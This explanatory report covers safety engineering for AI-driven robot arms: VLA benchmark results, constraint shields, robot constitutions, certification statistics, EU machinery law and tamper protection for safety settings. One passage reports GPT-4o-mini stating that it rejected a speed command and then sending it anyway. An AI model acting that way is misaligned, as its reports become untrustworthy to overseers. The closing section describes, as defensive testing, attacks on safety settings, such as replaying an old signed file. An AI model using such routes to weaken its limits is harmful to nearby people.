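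π0.5 did best overall. Its success rate ranged from 35% for grasping objects in unfamiliar orientations to 89% for one set of tasks with a person. OpenVLA never got above 22%. In the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, with unfamiliar objects and hand postures, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of trials and collided in 10%. Most of the other failures were probably harmless, because the researchers found that policies often hesitated until time ran out, got the arm into an awkward position or picked up the wrong object.

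Increasing the demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 lowered the collision rate only from 12.7% to 10%. At 150 trials per setting, the difference is about four collisions, which could be chance. Even if it is real, and each further tenfold increase in data cut the rate by the same proportion, it would take another 29 such increases to reach one collision in 10,000 trials. A conventional planner with exact knowledge of the scene succeeded in 87% of trials and never collided, so nothing in the tasks themselves makes collisions unavoidable.

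### Corrections during action generation

Developers can also apply a constraint while the policy is producing an action. π0.5 uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and turns them into an action chunk in ten steps. English and colleagues add a check after each step:

1. The software adds up the planned movements to predict where the gripper will be after each of the ten actions.
2. It computes the gripper's clearance from each obstacle, less a 1 cm margin. From one action to the next, this spare clearance may shrink by at most 90%, so 5 cm may fall to 0.5 cm but not below.
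3. If the chunk breaks this rule, the software finds the smallest correction, measured by the sum of its squares.
4. The network continues from the corrected chunk, so its remaining steps can adapt to the change.

Because the software corrects the whole chunk, it can start avoiding an obstacle early. Suppose the gripper must be 5 cm further left by the tenth action. The software spreads the correction over all ten actions because ten shifts of 0.5 cm have a smaller sum of squares (2.5) than two last-moment shifts of 2.5 cm (12.5).

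On SafeLIBERO, the policy with built-in constraints avoided collisions in 82.8% of runs, compared with 77.9% for AEGIS, which corrects each finished action from outside the policy. Its task success rate was 81.6%, compared with 68.1% for AEGIS. On the longest tasks, the success rates were 77% and 44%, respectively.

The comparison is uneven because English and colleagues took obstacle positions from the simulator, while the figures for AEGIS match those Hu and colleagues published from tests in which it had to locate obstacles from camera images. In Agarwal's tests of a similar shield, exact obstacle data reduced collisions by 9 to 11 percentage points, so this advantage could account for the whole five-point lead in safety. The large gain on long tasks does fit the explanation that the network adapts to corrections it receives early. But the method sometimes did worse than AEGIS. In one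 task it avoided collisions in 46% of runs, compared with 78% for AEGIS, possibly because its simplified shapes underestimated the clearance the arm needed.

The component that acts last determines whether such a constraint is inside or outside the policy. In the published algorithm, the software makes its final correction after the network's final step, so the network can't undo it. If the corrections stopped one step earlier, the network could move the gripper back towards the obstacle, and the constraint would strongly influence the motion but wouldn't be a hard limit.

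The constraint also passes the independence test in these experiments, because the geometry and the obstacle positions come from outside the network. It would fail if the positions came from the policy's internal estimate, since a policy that failed to detect a hand would also leave it out of the constraint. The method is therefore best understood as a shield that runs within the policy's software. It still isn't a hard constraint, because it models only the gripper and the algorithm has no fallback if the optimisation finds no solution. A designer could keep it for its smoother paths and add a separate shield after it.

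### Written rules in Google's models

Google DeepMind relies more on reasoning in words. Its early paper on the subject, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, argues that collision avoidance is no longer enough when robots can interpret scenes and talk to people. A robot constitution is a set of written rules for the model that controls the robot.

In the Gemini Robotics 2 family, the reasoning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the task and a separate VLA carries out the movement. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, the reasoning model can "trigger safety tool calls and bring the robot to a safe stop". A tool call is a request to another program. Given a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", the reasoning model can decline to have the VLA lift a 25 kg box, but it doesn't determine how the VLA moves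 a 15 kg box.

Google DeepMind doesn't present this as sufficient. It compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese and states that "no single slice is a perfect barrier". In the model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users to "not use the Robotics Models for safety-critical applications or work". Its card for the on-device VLA (2026) lists a limited ability to generalise to tasks unlike those in the model's training.

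Google DeepMind tests this kind of safety with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. According to its *Evals*, the newest, ASIMOV-Agentic, covers refusing tasks that break operating rules, triggering a protective stop when a person comes too close or hardware fails, keeping the VLA away from tasks it probably can't do, and asking people for help when an instruction is unclear.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) gives detailed scores for the previous version, ASIMOV-2.0, whose scenarios are based on hospital injury reports and on physical limits of robots, such as payload. The leading models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

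| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct, average of the three leading models |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% for the best model |
| Judge how severe an injury would be after the action | 66% for the best model |
| Point only to objects that the robot's rules allow | Rules broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

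Newer models have replaced all three and probably score higher. But the pattern matters for robots because scores fell as questions moved from describing a danger to choosing an action. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse.

Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini Robotics reasoning model on 200 extra examples, teaching it to list every object in the image and check each against the rule it was given before answering. They then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for pointing at a forbidden object. The trained model broke the rules less often than any other model they compared.

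### Judging a scene and moving safely

ASIMOV-2.0 tests whether a model answers questions about danger correctly. It involves no movement, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a robot moves safely. *LIBERO-Safety* tests both abilities, but in different models. Eight VLAs had to move an arm but didn't have to judge instructions. Two reasoning models looked at a still image and decided whether to refuse an unsafe instruction. RoboBrain 2.0 refused 80% of the openly malicious instructions but only 20% of the most subtle ones, while RynnBrain refused 56% and 36%.

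A model can judge a command correctly and still send the wrong one, as when GPT-4o-mini wrote that it was rejecting a speed command and sent it anyway. A correct judgement can also come at the wrong time. Google tested how accurately Gemini Robotics ER 2 could identify the moment when an event happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was 91.3% accurate, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. At the kettle's flow of 50 millilitres per second, stopping 0.96 seconds late would pour 48 millilitres too much.

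Engineers can still use a reasoning model's judgements safely if they let the model tighten a limit but never loosen it. Suppose a safety controller caps an arm's speed at 0.6 metres per second, and the model can request a cap of 0.2 when a child is near. If the model misses the child, the arm can move at up to 0.6, the same limit it would have without the model. If the model mistakes an adult for a child, the task takes longer.

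This works for speed because the safety controller also enforces its own speed limit. It has no such limit for the direction of a knife blade when the robot may pick up any knife in any way, so whenever the model gets the blade's direction wrong, nothing else stops the handover.

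## How the whole robot is tested and certified

A functional safety certificate covers a named safety function in a stated use, for example "the arm stops within 10 cm when something interrupts the light curtain". It is based on evidence about hardware faults and how engineers developed the function. It doesn't show that the policy behaves well, so a robot that passes someone a knife blade-first can still have a valid certificate.

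No one can certify a robot arm by itself as safe to work beside. ISO 10218-1 treats the arm as partly completed machinery and avoids the term "collaborative robot", because engineers can validate only a finished application as collaborative. Replacing a sponge in the arm's gripper with a soldering iron makes it a different application.

### From a hazard to a certificate

For an arm that hands cups across the counter of a staff canteen, the work has five steps:

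1. The company assesses the risks. It defines the intended use and the misuse it can foresee, and lists the hazards. Someone might lean over the counter for a cup, for instance, and the arm could hit their face.
2. It determines the required performance level. ISO 13849-1 bases this on whether the injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Serious injury, frequent exposure and a fair chance of escape give PL d. With almost no chance of escape, the requirement is PL e.
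3. Engineers design the protection. They first try to remove the hazard, perhaps by mounting the arm too low to reach a face. Then they add safety functions such as a speed limit, and finally they warn users about the remaining risks.
4. Testers inject faults. They cut an encoder cable, freeze a sensor reading or corrupt a message, and check that the arm stops each time.
5. Testers validate the finished installation with the real gripper, load and counter, including its stopping distances and contact forces.

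The order of priorities in the design step is also law in the EU under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). This regulation, known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027.

Fault injection checks what share of dangerous failures the built-in tests catch, which affects the performance level. Suppose the parts of a speed limiter fail dangerously twice per million hours. If the built-in tests catch 90% of those failures and stop the arm, 0.2 undetected failures per million hours remain, which is within PL d. If the tests catch only 40%, 1.2 remain and the limiter does not meet PL d.

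Software doesn't wear out, so it has no comparable failure rate. Under ISO 13849 and IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard for electronic systems, developers must instead provide evidence of how they wrote it, such as written requirements, code reviews and a test for each requirement. They can supply this evidence for a rule like "cut the power above 0.25 metres per second". But a VLA learns its behaviour from demonstrations, and nobody can review its weights line by line.

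### Testing the policy alone

The alternative is to run the policy and count failures. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in N hours is e<sup>−λN</sup>. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours therefore takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots working 20 hours a day would collect 2,000 hours a day and need 1,500 days, or just over four years.

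A single failure during the test raises the required test time to about 4.7 million hours, which would take six and a half years. Even a good policy may well fail at least once. If its true failure rate is 0.5 per million hours, half the permitted maximum, it has only a 22% chance of completing three million hours without a failure.

Companies also update their models far more often than every four years. With a new version each month, the same fleet runs for 60,000 hours per version. Even without a failure, that shows only that the failure rate is below 50 per million hours. Testing each version properly within a month would take 5,000 robots.

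Hours logged on the old model still provide some evidence about the updated one, since the two may behave much alike. But somebody has to show that they do in the rare situations that matter, and the fact that the weights changed only slightly doesn't establish this.

### What survives retraining

The evidence for a speed limit in the safety controller doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it can remain valid through any number of policy updates. But an update can break other assumptions that the evidence depends on.

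| Assumption behind the limit | Update that breaks it | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The arm carries at most 2 kg | The policy learns to lift 5 kg pans | Stopping and impact tests |
| The gripper holds only cups | The policy learns to use knives | The risk assessment |
| The robot stays upright while stopping | The company retrains the balance controller | Stopping tests on every floor and load |
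| The policy can't reach the safety settings | A new software agent gets a login | The security assessment |

A worse policy also triggers the limit more often. Suppose a speed limiter fails dangerously 0.5 times per million hours, and each failure lasts 100 hours until a routine check finds it. If the policy commands a speed above the limit once every 10,000 hours, it will do so during about 1% of these failures, which gives 0.005 unprotected incidents per million hours. If a retrained policy does so every 100 hours, the figure rises to about 0.32. But no policy can raise it above 0.5, provided that staff notice the first unprotected movement and take the robot out of service. This upper bound is a considerable advantage over testing the policy, where one bad update can invalidate all the test results.

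The EU Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. For example, a canteen would probably become a manufacturer in law if it fine-tuned its cup-handling robot to chop vegetables and therefore had to connect a light curtain to the safety controller.

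A monthly update that the manufacturer planned from the start is not a substantial modification, but according to the recitals of the EU Regulation, the original risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates. Since a model that hasn't been trained yet is hard to assess, the practical approach is to assume the worst output the policy could produce and show that the limits enforced outside the policy still protect people.

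### Simulation, safety cases and fleet data

Testers can gather evidence about a policy in less than four years by concentrating on potentially dangerous moments, which most operating hours don't contain. If the arm can hurt someone only when they reach towards it, and this happens once every ten hours, three million hours contain 300,000 such moments. A hundred robots that each face one staged encounter with a dummy every minute would complete that many in 50 hours, and a simulator could be faster.

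Testing with dummies or simulated people works only if the engineers have thought of every kind of dangerous situation and the stand-ins are as difficult for the policy as real people. Simulation is therefore better for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. Engineers can investigate any collision that occurs in simulation, but even a million runs without one are evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

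A safety case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence, can combine separate evidence for the policy and for the safety function that stops it. Engineers might show that the policy makes at most one dangerous movement per 1,000 hours, and that a separate safety function stops at least 999 of every 1,000 such movements. Together, these claims imply at most one unprotected movement per million hours. Showing the first with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 hours without a dangerous movement, which the fleet would log in a day and a half. Showing the second with the same confidence takes about 3,000 triggered stops without a failure. The combined claim then has at least 90% confidence.

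As with a judge model, the multiplication is valid only if the policy and the safety function don't tend to fail together. That is a reasonable assumption for a speed limiter that reads the joint encoders, but not for a person detector that uses the same camera as the policy.

Data from working robots can then show whether the assumptions hold. Agility Robotics wants companies to monitor deployed models for underperformance, new conditions and drift. Protective stops are useful for this because they are far more common than injuries. If an update raises them from 10 to 15 per robot per day, a fleet of 100 will log 500 extra stops on the first day. But the robot makes no protective stop for a person its detector misses, so a falling count can mean that the policy has improved or that the detector has got worse. Companies need separate sensors or recorded video to tell which.

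### Standards for robots and for AI in safety functions

The standards cover conventional safety functions well and learned ones poorly.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety of electronic systems | Published |
| ISO 13849-1 | Safety-related control systems of machines | Published |
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their applications | New editions published in 2025 |
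| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Published in 2024 as guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI and functional safety | Upcoming in June 2026 |
| ISO 13482, new edition | Service robots | In final approval in September 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance | Committee draft in mid-2026 |

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by whether the AI system carries out a safety function, influences one indirectly, or is separated well enough to have no effect on one. A VLA constrained by a separate speed limiter probably belongs in the second group, because its behaviour determines how often the limiter has to act. A learned balance controller that keeps a humanoid upright during a protective stop belongs in the first group.

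The document also divides AI technology into three classes: technology that engineers can develop under existing safety standards, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. It is a technical report and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product as complying with it.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to go further than the older standards and the guidance in TR 5469. Agility, which contributes to the new specification, wants companies to measure how well their AI models perform, detect AI failures and manage the remaining risks. Until the specification is published, the learned person detector in Agility's Digit 5 has to rely on the older documents.

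### Self-evolving safety components

Under the Machinery Regulation, the type of safety function determines who checks it before a machine goes on sale.

| Safety function | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller that the manufacturer builds into its own robot | The manufacturer |
| Conventional safety controller or person detector sold separately | The manufacturer, if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise an outside body |
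| Safety function with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning" | Always an outside body |

The outside body, called a notified body, is a test organisation that a member state has authorised. Harmonised standards are those whose references the EU has officially published. The EU listed the robot standard in 2026 under the old Directive. In April, the Commission was still preparing its first decision to publish such references under the Regulation, according to draft minutes of the EU's Machinery Expert Group (2026).

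The table doesn't include the policy itself. If a robot has a conventional safety controller and its VLA performs no safety function, the manufacturer can generally sell the robot in the EU without any outside body examining the VLA. This is defensible where the limits outside the policy are sufficient, but it leaves hazards such as the knife handover to the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights no longer change. The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that most deployed models are fixed in this way. It favours a broader reading based on what a system is capable of. Its *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* suggests that a pre-trained model may qualify if it adapts its behaviour during operation. Intertek sells testing, so the broader reading would bring it work.

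The recitals support both sides. One excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but it is hard to describe as programmed to execute a function. Another recital justifies outside assessment by the opacity of these systems and their dependence on data, both of which remain after the weights are frozen.

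The answer may matter little for a learned person detector sold as a separate product. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no harmonised standards on AI are available under the Regulation yet, so the manufacturer would probably need an outside body to examine the detector anyway. If a robot maker builds the detector only for its own robot, the answer could determine whether an outside body has to examine it at all. The Commission is preparing an official guide, but IBF Solutions warns that the draft chapters may still change.

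The Regulation also requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and that people be able to correct the machine at all times. A geofence can enforce the movement space, but the defined task is harder to enforce for a robot that is supposed to do whatever its owner asks.

### The AI Act's duties for machines

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, such as managing the quality of training data, keeping logs and reporting serious incidents. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. For machinery, the EU also took them out of the AI Act's direct regime. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by the same date. Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the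 Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of Europe's trade unions in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI brake doesn't recognise a worker. The forklift keeps no record that the driver or a safety representative could use to find out why. They argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee, and that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will transfer the AI Act's requirements.

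Their second point is strong. The delay is a weaker argument against the move, because the AI Act's duties for products wouldn't have applied before August 2028 anyway. The Machinery Regulation also addresses AI. It requires machines with self-evolving systems to be able to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. But the data are only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so this rule would give the forklift driver no right to see them.

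The dispute over "self-evolving" also matters under the AI Act, which classifies a safety component as high-risk only if the product needs outside assessment. If a frozen person detector doesn't need that assessment, it may also be exempt from the high-risk requirements due in 2028.

### Robots in homes

ISO 10218 doesn't cover home robots, so the relevant standard for them is ISO 13482. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a buyer's guide, reports that a new edition of ISO 13482 was in final approval in September but had not been published. It also reports that the same humanoid can fall under different standards depending on whether it works on a production line or as a service robot.

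In a factory, an integrator can measure the cell and test the robot inside it, but customers set up home robots themselves. The manufacturer therefore has to validate the robot for homes the company has never seen, including ones with stairs, toddlers and wet floors, or restrict where the robot may work. The Machinery Regulation directs manufacturers to take account of consumers' lack of expertise. It also exempts private owners from the manufacturer's duties if they substantially modify a robot for their own use, so an owner who installs a downloaded policy doesn't need to get the robot reassessed.

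The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's separate rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, but it doesn't specify whether a humanoid robot that washes dishes is such an appliance.

In early 2026, a standards committee under China's industry ministry published a standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI. A company can't certify a robot to this system, because it is a plan that sorts present and future standards into groups, including one for safety and ethics. The ministry began consulting in December on mandatory standards, which would have more force but haven't been written yet.

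### NVIDIA's inspection lab

NVIDIA runs an inspection lab for products that use its Halos safety package. When a robot maker applies, the lab checks whether the maker has integrated Halos correctly and met the requirements for functional safety, AI safety and cybersecurity. The lab compares the product with parts of Halos that have already been assessed, and issues an inspection certificate and a report. The robot maker takes these to an outside certifier, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which decides whether to issue the final certificate. Agility is using this process for its Digit robot.

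NVIDIA says the process saves time because robot makers don't have to re-evaluate the platform from scratch. This is a real benefit, and few outsiders know the chip as well as its designers. But NVIDIA also profits when products built on its platform pass. If its staff miss a weakness in the platform, an outside certifier who relies on their report may miss it too.

The lab is accredited under ISO/IEC 17020, a standard for inspection bodies. According to NVIDIA (2026), Laurie Locascio, president of the American standards institute ANSI, said that this confirms the lab's competence and impartiality. ANSI's own accreditation board granted the accreditation, so her statement isn't independent confirmation. The standard also lets suppliers own inspection bodies, as long as safeguards are in place.

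The EU has stricter rules for notified bodies, which may not design, supply or maintain the machinery they assess, or do consultancy that conflicts with their independence. NVIDIA's lab could hardly meet these rules for a safety function that runs on NVIDIA's computer and software, so where the Regulation requires a notified body, the outside certifier has to do the assessment.

Much therefore depends on how much of the lab's work the certifier checks itself. It could repeat a random sample of the lab's fault injections. If it repeats 30 and gets the same result each time, up to about 10% of the lab's results could still be wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 repeats. Publishing how often products fail the lab's inspection would also help.

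### Protecting safety settings against tampering

A performance level describes accidental failures, which usually affect one robot at a time. Somebody who steals the password to the safety settings could switch off the same safety function on many robots at once. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article sponsored by the security company VicOne, distinguishes functional safety, which deals with faults, from cybersecurity, which deals with deliberate manipulation.

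The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption, and to design control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks. The machine must show which safety software is installed and collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. It must also be able to keep a log of interventions and new safety software versions for five years.

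A log helps investigators after an attack but doesn't prevent one. The checksums that ISO 10218 requires reveal accidental changes, but an attacker who can rewrite a speed limit may also be able to calculate a matching checksum. A digital signature is stronger because the safety controller accepts only settings signed with a secret key, which the manufacturer can keep off the robot.

The policy's computer shouldn't be able to write to the safety settings. The Regulation forbids the machine from changing them, including while it is learning, if the changes could lead to a hazardous situation.

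Testers can use an approach similar to fault injection to check whether the policy's computer can weaken the safety limits. From that computer, they try to raise the speed limit, send unsigned settings and disconnect the safety controller from the network. They should also send an old settings file with a valid signature, made before the robot got a heavier gripper. A controller that checks only the signature will accept the file and restore a speed limit that is no longer safe, so it must also check the version number.
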